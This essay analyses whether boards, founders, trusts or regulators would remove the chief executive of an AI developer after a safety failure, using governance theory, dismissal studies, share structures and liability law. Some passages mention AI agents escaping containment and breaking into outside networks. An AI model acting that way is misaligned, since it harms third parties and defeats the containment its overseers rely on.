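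Small coalitions do want protection from dangers that threaten them personally. Quiroz Flores (2015) counted the sea-level stations that countries install to detect hazards from the ocean. Leaders with large coalitions installed more of them, but leaders in every kind of political system installed more if the capital was near the coast, where a flood could reach the ruling coalition.

### From countries to companies

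Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, applied the theory to listed American companies. They compared 372 randomly chosen companies with 91 that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. The private benefits were the pay and perquisites of directors and senior managers. The public benefits were dividends and growth in the company's market value, which reach every shareholder in proportion to their shares. (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith returned to companies in their book *The Dictator's Handbook*, where Hewlett-Packard is an example.)

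Companies don't report W or S, so the researchers had to estimate both. For W they counted officers and directors, and officers who received shares. For S they used the number of shares and how widely investors held them. They explain this choice with an extreme case. If 100 people each held one share and the company had 12 officers and directors, each shareholder would have about a 12% chance of a place in the next coalition. If a million people each held one share, the chance would be negligible. The 12 insiders would know they could never expect such good posts again, so they would stand by the chief executive "even in the face of appalling performance".

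Their results broadly fit the theory. The average company paid about 4% of its total benefits to insiders, and adding three people to the coalition reduced this to about 3%. Adding three people was also associated with about 10% higher growth in market value. The link is weaker when they compare each company only with itself over time. They attribute this to short records, which cover 3.2 years on average and in which many companies' coalitions barely change.

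Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mainly study fraud. Chief executives have more reason to hide poor results if a large coalition will dismiss them for those results. Companies with larger estimated coalitions were more likely to be accused of fraud. Before the alleged fraud, insiders at the accused companies received less than the model predicted, which suggests that the executives were protecting their jobs and not simply enriching themselves. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith fitted their model to data up to 1996 and applied it to later years, 85% of the cases in the highest risk category led to accusations, compared with fewer than 2.5% in the lowest. The sample includes all the known frauds but only some of the honest companies, so 85% is much too high for companies in general.

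None of this tests whether chief executives with small coalitions survive failures. A study by You, Shin and Chung, which the Strategic Management Society summarised in 2023, comes closer. They examined the boards of S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2018 and identified directors who resembled the chief executive in traits such as gender, race, age and background. Boards were less likely to dismiss the chief executive when these directors were powerful. Merely having such directors on the board made no significant difference.

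Allies protected the chief executive most when the company's performance was declining. According to You, Shin and Chung, directors close to the chief executive fear losing the favours that come with the relationship, so they unite to defend their ally when someone attacks. The learning view predicts that bad news will turn directors against a leader, but it seems to make this group more determined. A defender of the learning view could reply that directors who know the chief executive well have better reasons to think the decline is temporary. The study doesn't rule that out, and it concerns business results, not safety.

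Boards were also less likely to dismiss chief executives whom employees approved of, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Describes How Employee Opinion Impacts CEO Dismissal*, which reports on 338 companies between 2010 and 2018 using ratings from the website Glassdoor. The link was stronger where the company was doing well financially and the chief executive had less power over the board. If this holds for AI developers, staff approval may protect a leader most when the company is doing well.

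Close colleagues can also force a chief executive out. *Power dynamics within top management and their impacts on CEO dismissal* (2002) examines 387 large American companies and finds that other senior executives often play an important role when a board dismisses the chief executive and promotes an insider. One of them may get the job, so they have more to gain from the dismissal than most supporters do.

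### An AI developer's coalition

Applying the theory to an AI developer takes some guesswork, because none of these studies tested it there. A plausible winning coalition consists of enough directors to block a dismissal, the senior researchers who can build the next model, the investors who pay for it, and the suppliers of the computing power used to train it. Only the directors can formally remove the chief executive, but the company might not survive long without the other three groups.

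The private benefits differ by group. Researchers receive shares, senior posts and computing power for their own projects. Investors get the chance to buy into the next funding round, and suppliers get large contracts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat growth in a company's value as a public benefit because all its shareholders gain from it. That classification doesn't work for safety failures, because many of the people at risk own no shares. For them, the public benefit is safety, while equity is a private benefit of the coalition.

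Safety is largely, but not entirely, a public good, because the company can also lose customers, staff and money after an accident. But much of the harm from a dangerous system may fall on outsiders, and the coalition would bear only a small part of it. The theory therefore predicts that a leader can keep the post after serious harm to the public, as long as the shares keep rising and supplies keep coming. The same leader could be removed after a minor incident that made a key supplier cancel its contract.

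The coalition's response depends a good deal on whom the failure hits. If a developer's agents broke into the networks of its own main supplier, that supplier, like officials in a coastal capital, would probably insist on better protection. The coalition would be much less concerned if an agent broke into a small company elsewhere.

A global catastrophe would harm the supporters too, so even a small coalition would defect over that risk if its members thought it large enough and believed that a new leader would reduce it. Suppose each member of the ten-person coalition values avoiding a catastrophe at 500 units, and a new leader would lower the probability of one by one percentage point. The change is worth 5 units to each supporter, less than the 9 they would lose by defecting. At two percentage points it would be worth 10, and they would defect.

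### How the two views differ

The two views often make the same prediction. Under either view, a leader should lose their post after a damaging accident that reveals their carelessness. The predictions differ when the evidence counts against the leader but key supporters gain by keeping them, or when the evidence favors the leader but those supporters gain by removing them.

| Question | Learning view | Coalition view |
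|---|---|---|
| Which failures remove a leader? | Those that suggest the leader is careless or incompetent, including near misses | Those that cost key supporters more than a change of leader would |
| Who takes the blame? | Whoever the evidence points to, including the leader | Someone whose support the leader can do without |
| What happens when staff can leave for a rival? | Resignations over safety are evidence against the leader, while a threat to follow the leader out makes dismissal more costly | Staff have less to fear from a successor, so the leader must offer them more; if they would follow the leader out, other supporters have more to lose from a change |

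A near miss at a booming company would be a good test of the learning and coalition views. If it showed that the chief executive had ignored warnings, under the learning view directors should consider dismissal, even though nobody had lost anything. Under the coalition view, the supporters would have no reason to act. An accident that was nobody's fault but frightened off the main investors would also test the views, because only the coalition view would then give a reason to expect dismissal.

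Blame is harder to use as a test. If a company dismisses its head of safety after an incident and keeps the chief executive, the board may have found that the head of safety was responsible, or the chief executive may have blamed someone expendable. Outsiders would need an inquiry's findings to tell the difference.

### Where companies differ from countries

The theory depends on supporters' fear that a new leader will cut them off. But a new leader can't normally take back much of what an AI developer gives its supporters, such as shares that a researcher or investor already owns. Suppose 8 of a supporter's 10 units in the small coalition are such shares, and only 2 depend on the leader's favour. The expected loss from defecting then falls from 9 units to 1.8 (2 minus a 10% chance of 2), and a supporter would accept that loss for a public benefit worth 3.

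That changes if the supporters think the shares would lose value without the leader. In this example, they would stay loyal if they expected the dismissal to cut the shares' value by more than 15%. When a leader's supporters mostly hold shares, a reputation for being irreplaceable protects the leader more than the power to hand out favours does.

Staff can also leave for a rival company, which is easier than emigrating. If a rival would pay 8 units to any supporter whom the new leader shut out, a defector could expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 units, again giving up only 1.8. Competition for researchers should therefore make them less dependent on their leader and more willing to turn against a reckless one.

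But staff's ability to leave can also protect a leader. Staff can threaten to resign in the leader's defense, as most of OpenAI's staff did after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. And if the researchers who worry most about safety resign first, the remaining staff will on average care less about it, and the leader will be more secure in the post.

Unlike citizens, who can't sell their place in the selectorate, investors can sell their shares, though private companies often restrict this. The leader's allies can also buy out a critic. When an unhappy investor sells, the votes pass to someone who wanted to invest under the present leader, so the sale may strengthen the leader's coalition.

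The law also limits how a chief executive can reward supporters. A dictator can pay them from the treasury, but a chief executive normally needs the board's approval to issue shares, and directors who kept a leader in return for personal favours would breach their duty of loyalty. A board can still approve generous pay and share grants, but these limits make it harder for a chief executive to build up a secret reserve for a crisis.

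Directors appointed by a trust or foundation may have little to fear from a new chief executive, who has no formal power to replace them. A low W/S therefore gives them no reason to be loyal to the current leader, though they may still be loyal out of friendship or because they believe the company needs both them and the leader.

The model also assumes that supporters are equally important and want the same things. A developer's main supplier of computing power may matter more than a hundred researchers. Some researchers may have joined to make AI safe, and they might value a safer leader at 12 units where an investor would put the value at 3. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep such personal attachments and convictions small in their model to isolate the effect of institutions. At a company whose staff have strong opinions about the technology, those convictions could decide whether the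 leader stays.

A chief executive who owns enough of a company can keep the job without a coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect the job to become less secure as shareholdings become more concentrated, because insiders then have a better chance of keeping their own posts under a successor. At very high concentration they expect it to become more secure again, because the chief executive is in effect the owner. They say this can happen when the chief executive holds much less than half of the shares, if many small investors hold the rest.

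## The view that voting control decides

A chief executive who controls most of the votes for directors can remove any director who seems likely to vote for dismissal, and so doesn't need a coalition of supporters or the board's good opinion. People who hold this view would therefore read a company's charter before asking how bad a safety failure was or who caused it. They expect a founder with a majority of the votes to survive a failure that was plainly the founder's fault, and a chief executive without one to be at risk even after an accident that nobody could have prevented.

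Voting rights are easier to check than a board's private opinion of its leader, because a listed company has to publish them. But they can be hard to interpret, since one group may elect most of the directors while another votes on everything else, as at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, describes five classes of share. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and was still revising it on 17 November, the date of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale closed three days later at $83 a share, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

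| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
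| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Some of Anthropic's largest investors have almost no formal say because they hold non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values Amazon's non-voting shares at about $159 billion and those of Google's parent, Alphabet, at about $149 billion. The shares generally gain votes only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

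### What the trust can do

The trust is a purpose trust, which means that its trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim and not to benefit particular people. Its power has grown in stages. Under the original plan, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

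The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they have authority only through their choice of directors. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus also excludes them from daily management and from setting strategy. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei after a safety failure, they would have to persuade their four directors to dismiss him, or replace any who refused and let the new ones vote. They can't instruct the directors, who owe their duties to the company and must decide for themselves.

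If all seven directors attended, dismissal would take four votes, so the trust's four directors could do it alone only if they all agreed. The other three couldn't stop them by staying away, because four of the seven make a quorum under Delaware's default rules.

The trust has a majority of only one seat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, remarks that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trustees couldn't fill that seat as they liked, they would fully control only three directors, who could not outvote the other four.

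The trustees also need to know that something has gone wrong. The 2023 arrangement entitled them to advance notice of certain major decisions by the board, but a safety failure isn't a decision, so they would probably hear of one from the directors, who depend on the company's officers for much of their information. The learning view has the same weakness, but here the information passes through one more group of people.

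Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, attributes this to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' votes. This means Anthropic's nominating committee doesn't have to be independent, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on it. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. However, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that most directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

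### What the founders can do

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce that percentage. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their combined voting power is greater than 50.1%.

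Dario Amodei doesn't control the Class F share alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, and any four can normally decide how to use the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need more than four votes. Amodei and his sister would need the support of at least two other founders.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder had left and the other six split three to three on re-electing a director. If Class A shareholders voted 60% to 40% against the director, the Class F votes would also go 60% to 40% against, and the Class A shareholders' view would prevail. A serious quarrel among the founders could therefore give ordinary shareholders real influence, at least over three seats.

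The Class F share gives the founders no vote on the trust's four directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but that does not give them a majority of the board. They could fill the other three seats with Amodei's supporters and still fail to keep him as chief executive.

Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes how Founder LLC's power can also end under the terms in the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The share could therefore last about 18 months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. After that, the trust would keep its rights, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors.

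At that point the board would become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Staggered boards are a common defence against hostile takeovers, but this one could also keep the trustees from acting quickly after a safety failure, unless the charter lets them remove their own directors without cause.

### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's board majority protects the public only as long as these two groups don't unite against it.

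The prospectus cover doesn't explain how such an override would work. It gives Class E shares votes "only on certain limited matters", without listing the matters or the majority each requires. According to Libnanews, the trust's rights have their own conditions for amendment. The employees' votes therefore probably matter when someone proposes to change or end those rights, not each time the trustees appoint or remove a director.

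A board can remove a chief executive in one conference call, while a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so a shareholder override would come too late to prevent a dismissal. But if the override took away the trust's right to choose directors, the founders could use their 50.1% to elect a new board, which could reappoint the chief executive. Trustees who expected this might decide not to act.

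Much would depend on which employees hold the votes. Mowshowitz says Class E shares go to employees almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Most of the votes would then belong to people who had built up large holdings and promised to give much of them away. They may care more than their colleagues about the company's mission, but they may also have worked with the founders for years and trust them. The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so this way of bypassing the trust would end at the same time.

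Outside investors posed a similar threat before the offering, when a supermajority of them could end the arrangement with the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. An investor might have used that power because safety was costing too much. Employees are more likely to use theirs out of loyalty to the founders, or because they think the trustees have misjudged a failure. On the coalition view, Class E shares give staff a formal vote as well as the threat to resign.

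### OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no block of votes like the one Anthropic's founders share. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the operating company's directors and can replace them. Those directors can dismiss Altman by a simple majority, and investors can't elect other directors to keep him in his post.

Formally, the Foundation has the same role as Anthropic's trust. But at the time of the restructuring, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the operating company's board. If most of the shared directors want Altman to go, he can't appeal to the Foundation to replace them, because they control the Foundation too. If most of them support him, no separate body can overrule them. Anthropic's trustees could step in if the company's board was too friendly to its leader, but a Foundation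 run by the same people as the company would be unlikely to do so.

The Foundation's power also depends on the restructuring agreement that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. One of Fortune's interviewees would not be surprised to see OpenAI later ask them to modify the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

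### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta is the clearest case of voting control. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds super-voting shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions. These shares give him a majority of the votes. The directors could still dismiss him without a shareholder vote, but few would try, because he could then replace them and have the new directors reappoint him.

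Alphabet also has super-voting shares, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, holds none of them and has very few votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have a majority. Pichai's position is secure only while they don't agree to remove him. Founder control therefore doesn't always protect the chief executive. It could make a dismissal after a safety failure much quicker than at a company with thousands of small shareholders, because two people can replace the whole board.

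SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, contrasts that offering, which concentrated power in SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, with Anthropic's plan, which spreads it among seven founders. If xAI's systems caused serious harm, Musk could remove the head of xAI. His own position would depend on SpaceX's board and on the votes that elect it.

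| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | By what vote? | Can the chief executive block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, four of whose seven members the trust elects | Four directors, if all seven attend | Not alone; founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The operating company's board, which the Foundation appoints | A majority of directors at a meeting | Not by voting rights; Altman is one director among several |
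| Meta | The board | A majority of directors at a meeting | In effect yes, because Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| Alphabet | The board | A majority of directors at a meeting | No, but Page and Brin can if they act together |
| SpaceX | The board | A majority of directors, unless its rules require more | Yes, if Musk's shares give him a majority of the votes for directors |

### The founders' case for protection

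Founders who want this protection argue that investors may punish a company for being careful. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a new model for more testing would cost its developer 8 units in lost sales, but save it 3 units in expected accident costs and save everyone else 20. Society as a whole would gain 15 units, but the shareholders would lose 5. They might therefore elect directors who would release the model at once, whereas a founder they couldn't remove would be free to wait.

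Directors of a public benefit corporation may already weigh the public's 20 units, but that freedom has little effect if shareholders can replace them for using it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

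The evidence that protection helps companies in the long term is encouraging but indirect. Investors, at least, don't seem to have suffered from their lack of votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

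This doesn't prove that protecting founders caused the better returns. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors want the shares anyway, so these companies might have done well under any rules. Three years is also a short time to judge long-term decisions. Returns don't measure harm to outsiders, which protected founders are supposed to take into account.

Taylor's model, in which entrenchment costs shareholders money, supports the opposite view. But neither Taylor nor Ritter measured whether protected leaders spend more on safety.

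Protection from shareholders also doesn't remove the pressure to earn money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could therefore afford a costly delay, but not an indefinite one, because its suppliers will expect payment whoever controls the votes.

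The prospectus may be a poor guide to how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, since it has to appeal to investors. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the founders may sacrifice more than the document suggests. But he also concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The prospectus presents AI systems that help build their successors as central to the business, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without them.

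### The critics' case

Voting rules that protect a careful founder from removal protect a careless one equally well. Suppose a founder saves the company 2 units by skimping on tests, which adds 6 units to its expected accident costs and 20 to everyone else's. Shareholders lose a net 4 units, which gives them a reason to remove the founder, but they don't have enough votes to do it.

Critics can overstate the harm of taking away shareholders' votes, which makes the public less safe only where carelessness costs the company more than it saves. If skimping had saved 8 units and added only 3 to the company's accident costs, the shareholders would have gained 5 and had no financial reason to remove the founder, however much the public was harmed.

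The two examples can be put together. Protection gains society 15 units if the founder is careful, and loses it 24 if the founder is careless and shareholders would otherwise have stepped in. If p is the probability that the founder is careful, protection is worthwhile when

15 × p > 24 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 0.62. Now suppose that an independent trust would remove half of all careless founders and no careful ones. The expected loss falls from 24 units to 12, and p need only be above about 0.44. Protection from shareholders is easier to defend when somebody else can still remove the leader, provided that they can tell a careless leader from a careful one.

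Critics can point to Meta as an example. The Straits Times notes that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years beforehand it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings, where Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. The case fits the view that voting control decides but doesn't prove it, because a board without a controlling founder might also have kept a leader who had made the company so valuable.

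Anthropic concedes part of the critics' argument. In its prospectus, quoted by Financial Express, it says that the structure "may make it more difficult to replace our directors and management". The company presents this as a risk to shareholders, who could miss a good takeover offer, but the same difficulty would arise after a safety failure.

A founder with many votes and few shares also bears little of the company's losses. Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of Anthropic. If an accident cut its value by $100 billion, he would lose about $1.3 billion, or about $260 million once he had given away 80% of his shares. This weakens his financial reasons to prevent accidents and to rush out a product equally. Neither reason may matter much to a founder who has promised to give most of the money away.

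The listing does make it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. They now need to own only $2 million worth of shares, about 24,000 at the offering price, instead of 2% of the company. They would still have to overcome the safe harbour that protected the directors in *Drakes Landing*, and winning would not in itself remove anyone from their post.

### What the documents leave open

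A charter can show whether a chief executive has enough votes to keep the job. The documents support the voting view for Meta, where the chief executive can replace the board. They count against it for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives can't keep their jobs with their own votes. At Alphabet, the chief executive depends on the votes of two other people.

Voting rules don't establish whether the people who can remove a leader would do so. Four of the five trustee seats at Anthropic are filled. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government. They have plenty of institutional experience, but Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Such trustees might act quickly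 if a chief executive lied to the board, but they would find it harder to judge a technical warning that divided the company's own researchers.

The documents also don't show how far the founders would support each other after an accident. A prospectus records that four of them can decide a vote, but not which four would agree. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, which suggests that they would defend a colleague, but could also mean that they would take a colleague's carelessness more seriously than outsiders would.

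Voting rights may also matter less than this view implies. Jensen Huang has no super-voting shares at Nvidia, but the board reinstated him in November 2026, 11 days after accepting his resignation. Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they supply much of its computing power. If they refused to work with a chief executive after a safety failure, the trust's directors and the founders would have to take that seriously.

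## The view that regulators and courts must supply the threat

A charter can empower directors, trustees or founders to remove a chief executive, but it can't give them a reason to do so over safety. The fourth view holds that they usually have too little reason while the developer prospers, so the threat of removal has to come from people who don't share in the profits, such as regulators and judges.

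Helen Toner reached a similar conclusion after serving on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she says the board could no longer trust Altman because it wasn't getting the information it needed. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She says hardly anyone currently controls such companies, and she wants them to disclose how they make decisions and to admit independent auditors. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had argued in the *Economist* that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to protect the public without regulation.

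Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, also doubt that the company can supervise itself. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they tell the company's safety bodies that the abrupt dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are one side in a dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right, directors will hear less from the staff who see risks first.

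Outside pressure can put a leader's job at risk even if only the company is penalized. In the worked example for the learning view, a careless leader cost the company 10 units more than a careful one, and replacing the leader after an incident saved 3 units. If courts made the company pay for harm to outsiders, and this raised the difference to 30 units, replacing the leader would save 9. But this works only if the board is free to replace the leader. A founder who controls the board can stay in office while the company pays, so it matters whether a sanction applies to the leader personally.

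### The oversight duty

Delaware's oversight duty comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems. He also made liability very hard to prove, calling the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

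In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one but consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duty; even gross carelessness is not enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first route more promising. Three people died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had seen positive listeria tests, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the regulators' rules and that managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission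 critical" to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

In its Boeing ruling (2021), the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two crashes of the 737 Max had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on whatever the chief executive chose to report. The directors also allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem and let the aircraft keep flying. The court found that these allegations, if true, would support liability by both routes.

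In the McDonald's ruling (2023), the court extended the duty to officers. An officer must watch for red flags within their own area and report them upward, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The court at first allowed the claim, then dismissed the suit a few weeks later because it had found no adequate claim against the directors. They could therefore decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst.

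No Delaware court has yet decided such a case about an escaped AI agent. The safety of its models is surely mission critical to an AI developer, but a board that has a safety committee and receives regular reports would probably defeat a claim under the first route. The second route looks more promising after the break-ins of 2026, because a first incident is a red flag for the next one. Directors who heard that agents had broken into outside computers and didn't ask what had changed since would be in a similar position to Boeing's board between the crashes. A letter from dismissed safety staff could also count as a red flag, though directors who investigated and disagreed with it would have a good defence.

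### Why these suits rarely succeed

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so normally the board decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they show that at least half of the directors couldn't make that decision impartially, usually because those directors would face a substantial risk of liability. They have to show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses or demand documents through the lawsuit. They get most of those facts by using a separate right to inspect company records, which Delaware narrowed in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers. Shareholders may therefore never see a warning that circulated only in staff messages.

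The SolarWinds case (2022) is probably a closer parallel for AI companies than the cases about ice cream and aircraft. Hackers had put malicious code into SolarWinds' software, which thousands of its customers then installed. The committee responsible for cybersecurity hadn't reported to the full board on it for more than two years. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the claim, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. Courts are much more willing to find bad faith when directors knowingly tolerate illegal conduct than when they misjudge a business risk.

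New AI laws could therefore strengthen shareholders' oversight claims against a company's leaders, even if the company itself faces only a small fine. If a statute requires a developer to report incidents, directors who know that the company is concealing them are tolerating a breach of the law.

To sue, a shareholder must also generally have owned shares when the wrong occurred, so investors who first bought Anthropic shares in its November 2026 offering can't bring an oversight claim about failures that summer.

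Money recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Delaware law doesn't let a company reimburse directors for a settlement or judgment in such a suit, but it lets the company buy insurance that covers these payments. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

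Winning the suit wouldn't in itself remove the leader either. A separate provision lets the Court of Chancery remove a director whom a court has already found to have breached the duty of loyalty, but only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. A settlement produces no such finding. The provision also covers only directors, so a chief executive removed from the board could still run the company.

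### Bans and personal responsibility

The US Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It has to prove securities fraud and show that the person is unfit to serve. In 2018 it sought such a ban against Elon Musk over his tweet that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Under the settlement he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years and paid $20 million, but he remained chief executive.

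A ban applies to the leader personally, but it is imposed for deceiving investors rather than endangering the public, so careful disclosure offers some protection. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, including one that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors would struggle to claim later that they had not been warned of the danger, though the company could still mislead them about a particular incident.

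The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also name individuals in its orders. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, the FTC issued an order that bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The order didn't remove him from his post, but it required him to set up a data-security programme at any company he later ran that collected information on more than 25,000 people.

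Britain has gone further with banks. Since 2016, senior managers have needed regulators' approval before taking up their posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule and regulators prove that the manager responsible for that area didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, they can fine the manager or ban them from the industry.

Regulators have penalised a few senior people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, though he kept his post. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is a useful precedent for AI because regulators judged a technical failure by asking what the responsible manager had done to prepare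 for it.

An AI version could require each developer to name the executive responsible for containing agents during tests. After a break-in, a regulator would ask what that person had known and done. A chief executive would then find it harder to blame a junior employee, unless the company had assigned that employee the responsibility. Britain limits that problem by reserving certain responsibilities for senior managers, including the chief executive.

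### What AI laws do to leaders

The main AI laws penalise companies. They contain no general power to fine a chief executive for a safety failure or to remove one.

| Law | What it requires of leading developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
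| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

(The EU fine in the table applies to providers of general-purpose models. Prohibited uses of AI can cost up to 7% of turnover.)

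Leaders lose money from these fines mainly through their shares in the company. Dario Amodei owns 1.3% of Anthropic, so a $1 million fine would cost him about $13,000. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest EU fine in the table would be $1.5 billion, and someone who owned 1.3% of the company would bear about $20 million of it. If the company were valued at $2 trillion, that would be less than a thousandth of the owner's stake. The state laws matter more for the information they produce than for their fines, since directors can learn from an incident report or a protected whistleblower what the chief executive has not told them.

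OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California bear more directly on who runs the company. They require directors of the operating company to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model, and the company must notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. The agreements don't let the attorneys general choose or dismiss a chief executive. It is unclear whether keeping Altman after a failure would count as a safety matter, but if it did, the directors couldn't justify it by his value to shareholders.

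The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no penalty for leaders whose companies ignore it.

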